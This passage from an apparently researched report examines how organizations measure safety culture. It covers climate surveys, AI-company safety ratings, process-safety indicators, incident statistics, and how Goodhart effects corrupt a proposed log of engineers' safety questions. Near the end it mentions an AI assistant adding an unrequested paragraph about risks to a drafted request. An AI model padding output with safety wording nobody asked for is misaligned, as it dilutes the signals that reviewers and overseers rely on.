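How well a survey predicted injuries also depended on its content. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries across ten results. Ratings of safety reporting predicted injuries equally well, but in only three results. Groups with higher ratings for safety communication had slightly more injuries later, with a correlation of 0.19. That estimate comes from 96 groups and is compatible with no relationship, but it doesn't support the assumption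 that more talk about safety means fewer accidents.

Beus and colleagues also found that some surveys contained statements about how dangerous the job was. These statements made the link between past injuries and safety climate look stronger, because dangerous jobs cause injuries whatever the climate. A question log has the same weakness, because a team with riskier products may have more safety questions and more incidents, whatever its culture.

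### How quickly a survey goes out of date

Climate changes, so an old survey should predict less than a fresh one. Bergman and colleagues tried to measure how fast this happens. They took the chemical company's survey, which ran for a month in 2007, and linked it to more than 14,000 incidents in the two years before and the two years after. They sorted the incidents into four levels:

- **Learning events**, such as a leaking pipe, which staff could report if they thought others would learn from them
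- **Near misses**, where a slight change in timing or distance would have caused an incident
- **Minor incidents**, such as small cuts, or damage of less than $10,000
- **More severe incidents**, such as broken bones, or damage of $10,000 to $150,000

The company also had a fifth level, for deaths, permanent disabilities and greater damage, but these were too rare to analyze.

For each level, the researchers calculated the incident rate over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. They then checked how much of the variation between sites the survey explained beyond other known differences, such as how hazardous each site's chemical processes were. This comes close to testing whether a survey adds to what managers already know.

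The survey stopped being useful for predicting the more severe incidents after three months. Bergman told reporters that an assessment has "basically no predictive power" from the fourth month, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. The researchers advised companies to survey staff at least every three months, and preferably every month.

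That summary is too sweeping for minor incidents, which the survey still helped to explain over the full 24 months. But the 24-month rate includes the first few months, so this doesn't show that the survey could predict anything in the second year. Testing each later period separately would have been better.

The three-month limit is also imprecise. With only 42 sites, the researchers couldn't rely on statistical significance, so they counted the survey as useful if it explained at least 1% of the variation. On average, other known differences between sites explained about 31% of the variation in the more severe incidents. With a slightly different cut-off or a different company, the limit could have been two months or six. The general pattern is more believable because Beus and colleagues also found that the link between climate and later injuries weakened when injuries were counted over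 longer periods.

The survey explained almost nothing about near misses or learning events. Bergman and colleagues had expected this might happen for learning events. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a better climate may lead staff to report a larger share of events, which can hide a fall in the number that occur. The voluntary learning events are the records in the study most like a question log. An AI company that validated its log against a climate survey could therefore find no correlation, even if both reflected the culture.

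One study suggests that behaviour may give better warning than opinions do. According to Morrow and colleagues, Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that safe behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, while safety climate did not. Asking a question is also behaviour, though of a different kind from following a procedure.

### What people leave out of their answers

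Employees can usually tell which answers on a safety survey will look good. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7. Because nearly everyone agreed, the answers revealed little about differences between plants, and this group of statements predicted performance worst. Statements about managers and colleagues got lower scores and predicted performance better. A company writing its own survey should therefore ask what happens when people raise concerns, rather than whether they believe in raising them.

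Careless or distorted answers are harder to fix. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* analyzed 110,014 responses from US naval aircrew, collected over ten years, and found substantial non-random response bias. Surveying more people would not remove this bias, because errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out the way random errors tend to.

Surveys also miss the people who don't answer. The response rate was 48% in the nuclear study and 58% at the chemical company, where the global director for health and safety sent the survey link and site leaders received weekly counts of completed surveys. Suppose the 58% who answer give an average of 4.1 out of 5, while the other 42% would have given 3.5. The true average is then 3.85, which is 0.25 below the survey result. Most of the chemical company's sites probably differed from each other by less than that,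 since the standard deviation between them was only 0.20.

A survey can also give accurate results about the wrong group of people, as Boeing's survey of its certification staff may have done before the 2024 panel blowout. A question log has a similar gap because it leaves out people who never ask questions.

### Outside ratings of AI companies

Outsiders have mostly had to judge AI developers' safety culture from published documents and news reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, based on evidence available up to June 3, 2026. One indicator, on reporting culture, concerns whether employees feel they can safely report worries about AI safety. The experts judged this from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents.

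Reporting culture is graded only as part of governance and accountability, where it is one of four indicators. The other three are company structure, the openness of whistleblowing policies and the quality of those policies. Each expert could weight the four as they liked. For the whole area, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

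The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies, not their staff, and five of the nine replied. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policies, which a company can describe accurately even if its engineers are afraid to speak. In its index, the institute gives Meta as an example of this gap. It calls the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

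*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessment in which most companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, relies even more on documents. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, checking whether a commitment was present but not how good it was. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Anthropic came first in both assessments, but they are not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and also drew on SaferAI's evidence. Neither assessment can give early warning of a change in culture, because staff could lose confidence in their managers months before a company rewrites its documents, or without the documents changing at all.

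A staff survey would be more direct, and the nuclear industry has shown that one can be run across competing companies. For its 2010 survey, INPO, the industry's own body, gave the same statements to a random sample of staff at almost every plant in the country. An auditor or industry group could do the same at AI companies, with statements such as "At this company, safety testing takes priority over launch dates." Independence would matter because engineers are more likely to be frank with an outside body that promises never to show their individual answers to their employer.

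### How a question log compares

| | Climate survey | Question log |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At intervals the company chooses | Continuous |
| Cost | Staff time in every round | Little to collect, more to classify and check |
| Coverage | Everyone invited, though about half may not answer | Only people who ask |
| Candour | Can be anonymous, but people may give the approved answer | People write because they need an answer, but usually under their own names |
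| Comparability | Same statements for every site | Depends on each company's tools and rules |
| Proven prediction | Modest links with later injuries and plant performance | Only indirect evidence, such as the study of hotlines and lawsuits |

Surveys are clearly easier to compare and better proven as predictors than the log, whose main advantage is that it runs all the time. If a survey loses most of its value for predicting severe incidents after about three months, a company that surveys its staff once a year has no up-to-date survey results for the other nine.

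Such a company could run more surveys. Eight statements might take two minutes, so a monthly survey of 5,000 employees would take about 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. That workload is manageable, but people may stop answering carefully by the fifth or sixth round. The company could instead survey a different twelfth of its staff each month. If everyone answered, it would get about 400 responses a month, which is plenty for a company-wide average, but only five from a department of 60.

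If a log shows that safety questions from one department have fallen sharply, the company could send that department a short survey without waiting for the annual one. The survey can also count the people who had a concern and kept it to themselves, which the log can't. Suppose 60 of a department's 200 engineers say in March that they had a safety concern in the past month, and 45 of them say they asked someone about it. By June, the number who asked has dropped to 30. If 40 engineers report having had a concern in June, the share who asked is still 75%, and people probably just have fewer concerns. If 60 report one, the share has fallen to 50%, and the manager needs to find out why.

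This survey relies on engineers admitting that they stayed silent, so it should be anonymous even if the log isn't. It also can't count concerns that nobody had, so an untrained department could still get good results.

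## How incident counts and other early indicators perform

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Before the explosion, the site's rate of recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) was a third of the industry average, and it improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce extra. Three people died at the refinery that year, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, took these figures from the inquiries into the explosion and asked what companies like BP should measure.

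BP funded one of the inquiries, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel found that BP had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety concerns hazards such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions in the plant, which can kill many people at once. The trade journalist Izundu quoted the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety.

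An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in complaints about rude chatbot replies as evidence that its model won't help someone build a weapon. A single figure for the share of practitioners' questions that concern safety has the same weakness.

BP already had a better measure, the number of leaks and spills at Texas City, but nobody's bonus depended on it. That number rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

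### Measuring whether controls work

The Baker panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, but Hopkins thinks this was wrong. The injury rate failed because it measured the wrong hazard, and the count of leaks, which the panel also called lagging, got worse for two years before the explosion. The panel's own main recommendation was a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are all failures that have already happened.

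The American Petroleum Institute later set out four tiers of indicators in its Recommended Practice 754. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers events that challenge a plant's safety systems, and Tier 4 covers everyday discipline, such as finishing inspections on time. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* describes the first two tiers as lagging indicators and the other two as possible leading indicators. The first two are also more clearly defined. In CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), an industry guide, whether a leak counts depends on the process's role, the amount released, the location and how sudden the release was.

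Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its own guide, HSG254, in 2006, the year before the Baker panel reported. According to Risktec's *Measuring safety*, the guide followed an investigation into a 2000 incident at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland. It tells companies to list the controls that prevent a major accident and choose a leading and a lagging indicator for each. Hopkins found three types of indicator among the guide's examples. The table shows each type for a refinery alarm and for an invented AI equivalent, a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

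| Type of indicator | Refinery alarm | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned filter tests done before release |
| Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Share of dangerous test prompts that get through |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail during operation | Dangerous answers that reach real users |

The guide sometimes treats failures found by testing as leading indicators and sometimes as lagging ones. Hopkins concluded that the label matters little and that an indicator is useful if it shows how well the controls are working. He prefers to count failures in use wherever they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Where they don't, he recommends counting earlier events, going back only as far as needed to find ones that happen often enough. Fatalities can be a sensible measure for a whole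 industry but useless for a single site, which may go years without one.

A question about the AI filter shows that somebody thought about it, which is further removed from actual harm than anything in the table. By Hopkins's rule, a company that can count the dangerous prompts that get through should count those before it counts questions. The case for logging questions is stronger where no control exists yet. If a team is building a new kind of product and nobody has worked out how it could hurt people, there is no filter to test, but engineers may already be asking what could go wrong.

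Hopkins also distinguishes warnings from indicators. Before an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, an unusual cold-temperature incident there should have alarmed people, but it was too odd to be part of any regular count. One strange question from an engineer could be a warning of the same kind, so somebody should read the questions as well as count them.

### How little a small count shows

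How many events make a meaningful rate? Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, worked this out for recordable injuries in construction. TRIR is the total recordable incident rate:

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a firm of that size with one injury has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. The 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the firm has two injuries the next year, its reported rate doubles, but the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29 and the change could easily be luck. A firm whose true rate stayed at 1.0 would have no injuries in 37% of years, one in 37%, and two or more in 26%.

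Larger firms have the same problem. Hallowell and colleagues compared a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) with one that had 24 in 6 million hours (a rate of 0.8). The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, even though the first is almost twice the second. A firm would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

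They then analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organizations. They attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in recordable rates to chance, and past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with more than 100 months of data. Safety work could still make a difference, because a firm's practices may determine its average rate over a decade even if chance determines most of the variation from month to month.

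Serious failures at an AI developer are much rarer than cut fingers on a building site. A company that averaged three serious incidents a year would still have none in about one year in twenty. A question log kept during such a year could contain a good warning with no incident to confirm it.

### Whether leading indicators lead

Managers would rather have a leading indicator, one that changes before incidents occur, than wait years for incidents to accumulate. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies published since 2010 that compared leading indicators with outcomes such as injuries. All but one reported a favourable effect, but the reviewers judged that only 27 provided evidence of one.

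The evidence that the indicators caused the improvements, or even came before them, is weak. None of the studies was a controlled experiment, and 41 of the 48 had a moderate or high risk of bias. Seventeen measured the indicator and the outcome at the same time, so they can't show which changed first. The indicators included new procedures, safety climate and audits, and the largest group of studies came from construction. The reviewers also relied mainly on published work, and companies have little reason to publish results for an indicator that predicted nothing.

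A study that Helen Lingard and three co-workers published in 2017 is more useful here, because they tested both directions. They followed a single large infrastructure project from January 2010 to January 2015, recording injuries along with safety activities such as audits and toolbox talks (short safety briefings on site). A question log would need the same kind of test, which works roughly like this:

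1. Turn each record into a monthly rate, such as talks or injuries per 1,000 hours worked, so that a busy month doesn't push everything up together.
2. Compare the talks in each month with the injuries one month later, then two months later, and so on. A correlation at these delays suggests that talks lead injuries.
3. Do the reverse, comparing injuries with the talks that came afterwards. A correlation here suggests that talks follow injuries.
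4. Forecast each month's injuries from earlier injuries alone. Add the earlier talks and see whether the forecast improves. Then forecast talks in the same way, first from earlier talks and then with earlier injuries added.

Steps 2 and 3 are called cross-correlation. Lingard's team used a method called vector autoregression, which carries out the fourth step for several indicators at once. With only two indicators and a delay of one month, the equations are:

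injuries this month = *a* + *b* × injuries last month + *c* × talks last month + error

talks this month = *d* + *e* × talks last month + *f* × injuries last month + error

Talks help to predict injuries if *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, injuries help to predict talks if *f* does, and both can be true at once.

The fourth step matters because cross-correlation can make a lagging indicator look like a leading one. Suppose an AI company releases a model every four months, and each release causes an incident. The incidents fall in March, July and November, and staff ask a burst of safety questions in April, August and December. The questions are a reaction to the incidents, but each burst also comes three months before the next incident, so the cross-correlation at a three-month lag would be perfect. But earlier incidents already predict the July incident, so adding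 the April questions would not improve the forecast.

Lingard's team found that safety talks, observations of workers' behaviour and audit results helped to predict later injury rates, according to *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020). Injury rates also helped to predict later changes in the number of talks, audits, observations and reviews of procedures. The obvious explanation is that managers respond to injuries by holding more talks. If the talks then prevent some injuries, a comparison within the same month could mix the two effects and show no relationship.

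These delays come from one project with about 60 months of data, so they may not apply elsewhere. Correlations can also appear by chance. An analyst who tried ten indicators at six delays in both directions would calculate 120 correlations and should expect about six to look significant by luck. For a question log, it would be better to choose one measure and one or two delays before looking at the results.

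Yorio and colleagues ran their own test on 24,910 US mines from 2006 to 2017. After allowing for hours worked, each additional near miss in one year raised the odds of a fatal accident in the next by about 3%. This is a small difference because fatal accidents were so rare. On their figures, a mine had a fatal accident in roughly one year in 430, and ten additional near misses would raise that to about one in 320.

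The link in the other direction was stronger. Mines that had a fatal accident reported 67% more near misses the following year (95% confidence interval 25% to 122%), though they had no clear increase in injuries. More may have gone wrong at these mines, but people probably also became more careful about reporting after a death. Both results could also arise because some mines are more dangerous than others of the same size and have more accidents of every kind each year. Comparing each mine with its own past would have helped to rule this out.

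The mining study also found that recordable injuries without lost time predicted later fatal accidents, with the odds rising by 4% for each injury. Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths, but they studied ten construction organizations, which were probably too few to detect an effect this small.

### What counts of AI incidents measure

Public counts of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. People submit reports, mostly news stories, and the database's editors group them into incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a separate monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world.

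A chatbot's dangerous advice will probably reach these databases if the customer tells a reporter, but probably not if the developer finds it in its own records and quietly fixes the problem. Suppose 100 incidents happen one year and reporters cover 10. The next year only 80 happen, but reporters are more interested in AI and cover 20. The database would show incidents doubling while the true number fell by a fifth. Well-known companies also attract more coverage, and more people use AI every year, so a company's count can grow even if each conversation becomes safer.

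Mandatory reporting makes incident counts less dependent on reporters. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a separate article covers high-risk systems. The voluntary code of practice for advanced models sets deadlines for a developer's first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to someone's health.

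California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

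These duties cover different events. If someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody was hurt, the European code would call for a report within five days. California's law covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A company that began following the code could therefore report more incidents without becoming less safe. Early totals may also rise as developers learn what they have to report. Totals in England's national reporting system similarly rose when more hospitals joined.

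The legal thresholds are high enough that a typical developer may report nothing for years. The reports are therefore of little use to a single company that wants to know whether its question log works, though they are valuable to regulators, who can look across the whole industry. Outsiders who see only anonymized summaries don't know which company's log to compare them with.

### What to test a question log against

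An AI developer would have to find its outcomes in its own records. None of the likely candidates is ideal:

| Outcome | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Closest to real harm | Very rare |
| Near misses | More common | Staff have to report many of them |
| Missed evaluations | Frequent, with exact dates | A test done on time may be a bad test |
| Audit findings | Don't depend on the team speaking up | Depend on how hard auditors look |
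| Staff departures | Exact dates, easy to count | People leave for many other reasons |

Reported near misses could mislead as a measure of trouble, because a willingness to speak up increases both these reports and the number of questions. If a team became more open, its question log would seem to predict trouble when it only reflected that openness. The company could avoid this by counting near misses that software detects, such as an AI agent trying to reach a database it has no permission to use.

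Departures have a different flaw, which is that they can directly reduce the number of questions. If the two people who ask most of a team's safety questions resign, the total will drop even if their colleagues ask as many as before. An analyst would have to look at questions from before anyone gave notice, and should exclude the people who later left to see whether their colleagues were also asking fewer. Even then, people could leave a team with an excellent culture because a rival offered higher pay.

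Missed evaluations are probably the best indicator to start with, because they are frequent enough for a rise to be distinguished from chance. Suppose a company averages two serious incidents a year and requires 300 safety evaluations a quarter, of which teams usually miss 30. Even with no change in the underlying risk, it would have four or more incidents in about one year in seven. But if misses were independent, teams would miss 45 or more evaluations by chance in fewer than one quarter in a hundred. A major deadline could make many teams miss evaluations together, so the analyst should also compare teams facing the same deadline.

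A missed evaluation belongs to Hopkins's first type, safety activity, so it shows whether people did the work, not whether the model is safe. Audits can fill part of that gap. Each quarter, auditors could repeat a random sample of finished evaluations with the same checklist and record how often the original evaluators had overlooked a serious problem. The auditors shouldn't know which teams had been asking questions, in case that affects how hard they look. Serious incidents would still provide a check over many years, preferably with several companies pooling their records.

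Acting on a warning can also make it harder to tell whether the warning was accurate. Suppose the log shows a sharp drop in questions from 20 teams, 8 of which would miss an important evaluation without intervention. Managers visit all 20 and prevent 6 of the misses. The remaining 2 misses may be no worse than the rate in the rest of the company, so the log looks useless even though it helped prevent the other 6.

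The company could instead visit ten of the 20 teams, chosen at random, and visit the others only if a question describes an immediate danger. In this example, about four of the unvisited teams would miss an evaluation, compared with one of the visited teams. Results from the unvisited teams would show whether the log predicts anything, and the difference between the groups would show whether the visits help. With only ten teams in each group, the company would need to repeat this for several quarters before trusting the result.

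## What happens when safety wording is rewarded

If managers visit teams whose safety questions have dropped, engineers will soon realize that someone is counting those questions. Some may then add safety terms to their questions without doing anything differently. The log would still accurately record what they typed, but managers could infer much less about the culture from it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

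The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate a stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach, which Goodhart (1984) looks back on in *Problems of Monetary Management*. They removed direct limits on bank lending, partly because they inferred from the relationship that interest rates alone could control the money supply. Within about two years, one important measure of money was growing far faster than the relationship predicted. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought the change of approach had itself caused much of the growth by encouraging banks to compete for deposits.

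Goodhart turned the experience into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that a reliable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the same decade, while studying how governments evaluate social programs. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". One of his examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solved. In some places, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and a sociologist who studied the practice believed that many of these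 confessions were false.

If safety wording is rewarded, it could stop being a sign of concern in a question log, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. The reviews themselves could also get worse, consistent with Campbell's law, because reviewers who have to read hundreds of requests padded with safety wording have less time for the few that describe a real danger.

### Four ways the link can break

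Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when somebody optimizes a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal, and the statistical relationship between the two collapses. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together. In a question log, the goal might be real attention to hazards, and the proxy might be the safety share.

Regressional effects arise because no proxy is exact. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so the highest safety shares will tend to reflect both concern about safety and luck. Suppose the average share is 10% and half of the variation between teams is noise. Then the best guess for the underlying share of a team at 20% is 15%. If the company gives that team a prize, the team's share will probably fall the next quarter, and the prize will seem to have backfired. Teams with very low shares will likewise tend to improve after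 a visit from managers, even if the visit did nothing. This is another reason to choose at random which teams to visit.

Extremal effects occur when a measure moves outside the range people have studied. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. Even if teams with a safety share of 15% miss fewer evaluations than teams at 5%, a team at 60% may not be safer still. It may be in the middle of a crisis, or it may have stopped building anything.

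Causal effects occur when an organization's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills may build so many that they change the wind. Similarly, a company that adds a compulsory safety question to every launch form will raise its share of safety questions even if its engineers are no more concerned about safety.

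Adversarial effects come from people who have goals of their own. In the traditional example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, if reviewers favor safety wording, an engineer who wants approval by Friday will be tempted to use it whether or not the team has analyzed any hazards.

### When reviewers favour safety wording

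A calculation shows how much damage this could do. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a review team receives 1,000 requests in a quarter, and 30% of them come from teams that have analyzed the hazards of their product. 80% of these teams' requests use safety wording, such as "failure modes" or "misuse", compared with only 10% of requests from other teams. Reviewers notice the pattern and start approving requests faster when they use safety wording. The other teams learn about this, and the share of their requests that use such wording rises from 10% to 60%.

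| | Hazards analyzed | Hazards not analyzed | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| With safety wording, before | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| With safety wording, after | 240 | 420 | 660 |

Before the change, 240 of the 310 requests with safety wording (77%) came from teams that had analyzed hazards. Afterwards, 240 of 660 did (36%), only slightly above the 30% one would guess without reading the request.

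The share of requests with safety wording has risen from 31% to 66%, but the number of teams that have analyzed their hazards has not changed. An executive who saw only the rise in safety wording would probably conclude that the safety culture had improved enormously.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

share of worded requests with real analysis = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

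Here *p* is the share of all requests that come from teams with a real analysis, *a* is how often those teams use safety wording, and *b* is how often the others do. How well the wording identifies teams with a real analysis depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. That ratio was 8 to 1 before reviewers began to favour the wording and 4 to 3 afterwards. If *b* rose to 80%, matching *a*, the wording would not help distinguish the two groups.

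Nobody in this example has to lie, because a team can truthfully write "we have considered possible misuse" after a two-minute conversation. The reviewers also behaved sensibly at first, because favouring a phrase that is right 77% of the time saves work. Their shortcut fails only because other people can copy the phrase with almost no effort.

The most important assumption is how many teams would copy the phrase. Nobody has measured this at an AI company, but researchers have studied how people in other fields reword requests when a gatekeeper's decision depends on the wording.

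### Doctors and insurers

American health insurers often require a doctor to justify a treatment before they will pay for it. For Wynia (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, researchers mailed a survey to a random national sample of 1,124 practicing doctors in 1998, and 720 replied. It asked whether, in the past year, they had used any of three tactics to get a patient's care covered. FPM's *Monitor* (2000), a news column in a journal for family doctors, gives the share who had used each one "sometimes" or more often:

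| Tactic | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating how ill a patient was | 28% |
| Changing the official billing diagnosis | 24% |
| Recording signs or symptoms the patient did not have | 10% |
| At least one of these | 39% |

Doctors who said they had to "game the system" to provide good care had 3.7 times the odds of using these tactics. Those who felt short of time with patients had 1.7 times the odds. But doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were about as likely to use them as other doctors. Threatening to punish misleading requests might therefore do little to prevent them.

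The figures rely on doctors admitting to deception, so the true rate may have been higher. Wynia's survey also took place only once, so it can't show directly that the insurers' rules caused the behaviour. Of the doctors who used the tactics, 54% said they did so more often than five years earlier, but they were relying on memory.

Many doctors seem to have thought of this as helping patients. Freeman and Rathore (1999) had already found that many doctors approved of deceiving insurers to obtain medically necessary care for a patient. Similarly, an engineer who sincerely believes that a product is safe and that the review is a slow formality may see a few borrowed phrases as a harmless way to get a useful product to its users.

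Sometimes the person reviewing a request tells the applicant what to say. In Medical Economics' *Managed care can lying be good medicine*, a doctor describes spending 45 minutes trying to get a scan approved, until the insurer's clerk explained that the word "headache" would get it approved. A helpful reviewer at an AI company could easily tell a team which phrases will get its request through.

The words can also become a convention that both sides only partly understand. A doctor quoted in *Motives and modifying factors for giving or rejecting psychiatric diagnoses*, an interview study, wanted to give a patient medication for anxiety before an exam but didn't think the patient had an anxiety disorder. The doctor recorded the disorder anyway and called it "a functional diagnosis, if you like, and not a factual one". Anyone who later used those records to count anxiety disorders would include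 this patient.

### Hospitals, targets and grants

Hospital billing shows how far wording can drift over several years. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays hospitals more for a patient with major complications, and many other insurers use similar rules. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 38 million hospital stays in five states from 2011 to 2019. Relative to population, the number of stays hospitals coded at the highest severity level rose by 41%.

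To estimate how much of this increase came from changes in coding, the researchers modelled how hospitals had coded patients in an earlier year, using factors such as age, health on admission and length of stay. They then applied the model to later patients. It predicted that the number would rise by only 13%, which left two thirds of the increase unexplained.

Crespin and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the effect of coding, because patients may have become sicker in ways the data didn't capture. They also couldn't separate fraud from more accurate record-keeping. Among patients hospitalized for heart failure, for example, the use of one code for a specific type rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Hospitals had probably been recording some cases of that type under a vaguer code. Similarly, a team that starts writing "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that hijack an AI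 system) instead of "security bug" may be describing the same problem more precisely. Its safety share could rise without any deception or change in culture.

Other organizations have met a target by relabelling things. English hospitals once had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from a foundation that funds social research, recounts the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them "beds". Others brought in extra staff while officials were measuring, and cancelled operations elsewhere to do it. An AI company that measured its safety questions in one known month a year should expect staff to ask more thoughtful questions than usual that month.

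Gatekeepers can also penalize words. In early 2025, after President Trump issued orders against diversity programs, staff at the US National Science Foundation checked research grants against a list of terms that included "women" and "diversity". Some researchers removed such terms from their proposals in response. An ecologist who replaced "species diversity" with "variety of species" would still be doing the same research, but a count of the word "diversity" would fall. If an AI company's lawyers discouraged engineers from writing the word "unsafe", its question log could change just as quickly.

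These cases make it plausible that engineers would adopt rewarded wording, but we can't tell from them how many would. Engineers may have a weaker incentive, because a hospital earns money from each code and a doctor may be trying to relieve a patient's pain, while an engineer may gain only a few days. But engineers also face less legal risk, since writing a vague sentence about safety isn't a crime, as a false diagnosis can be.

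### Responsible AI language

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organizers replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. The number of papers discussing social consequences would have jumped sharply in 2020 because of the rule. Some authors may well have thought hard about their statements, but the presence of a statement was no evidence that they had.

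Companies also have reasons to use the language of responsibility in public. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek with their technical documents, looking for terms such as "safety", "fair", "transparent" and "human rights". Google and OpenAI used many of these terms on their websites, but none of the four companies explained there how its commitments shaped its chatbot's design. None named a person or group accountable for responsible AI either.

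The technical documents, which covered every company except xAI, contained 391 uses of the terms in 97,854 words, or 0.4% (misprinted in the paper as .004%). Nearly half were forms of "safety" or "safe", and "human rights" never appeared.

This is limited evidence of a gap between talk and practice. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that companies don't write technical documents to explain their responsibility, and 0.4% isn't obviously low for a manual about how a model works. Keyword matching is a problem here too, because "open" accounted for 34 of DeepSeek's 65 matches, and a technical report can use that word for many things besides openness to the public. The comparison also covers only one point in time, so it can't show that companies changed their language because customers or regulators rewarded it.

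DeepSeek is an exception to the idea that a company's wording reflects its practice. Its technical report mentioned safety once, in a chart. Yet its researchers later put a model through peer review and released information that others could use to check it, which Aaronson and Moreno count as responsible behaviour. A count of safety words would miss this.

### When an AI drafts the request

Copying safety language used to take some effort. Now an engineer can ask an assistant to write the whole request, and the assistant may add a paragraph about risks unasked. If an assistant did this for all 1,000 requests in the invented example, every request would contain safety wording, but only 30% would have an analysis behind them.

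Hospital records offer a parallel from before AI assistants. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin) reports that after a 2007 reform rewarded more detailed coding, hospitals with electronic records documented relatively more of the top billing codes than hospitals without them, plausibly because electronic records made each code easier to document. With AI assistants, adding safety wording takes almost no effort.

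The best evidence on how AI models have changed the wording of a public forum comes from *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026). Liu studied 3.8 million answers posted between January 2019 and March 2024 on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. The study tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore".

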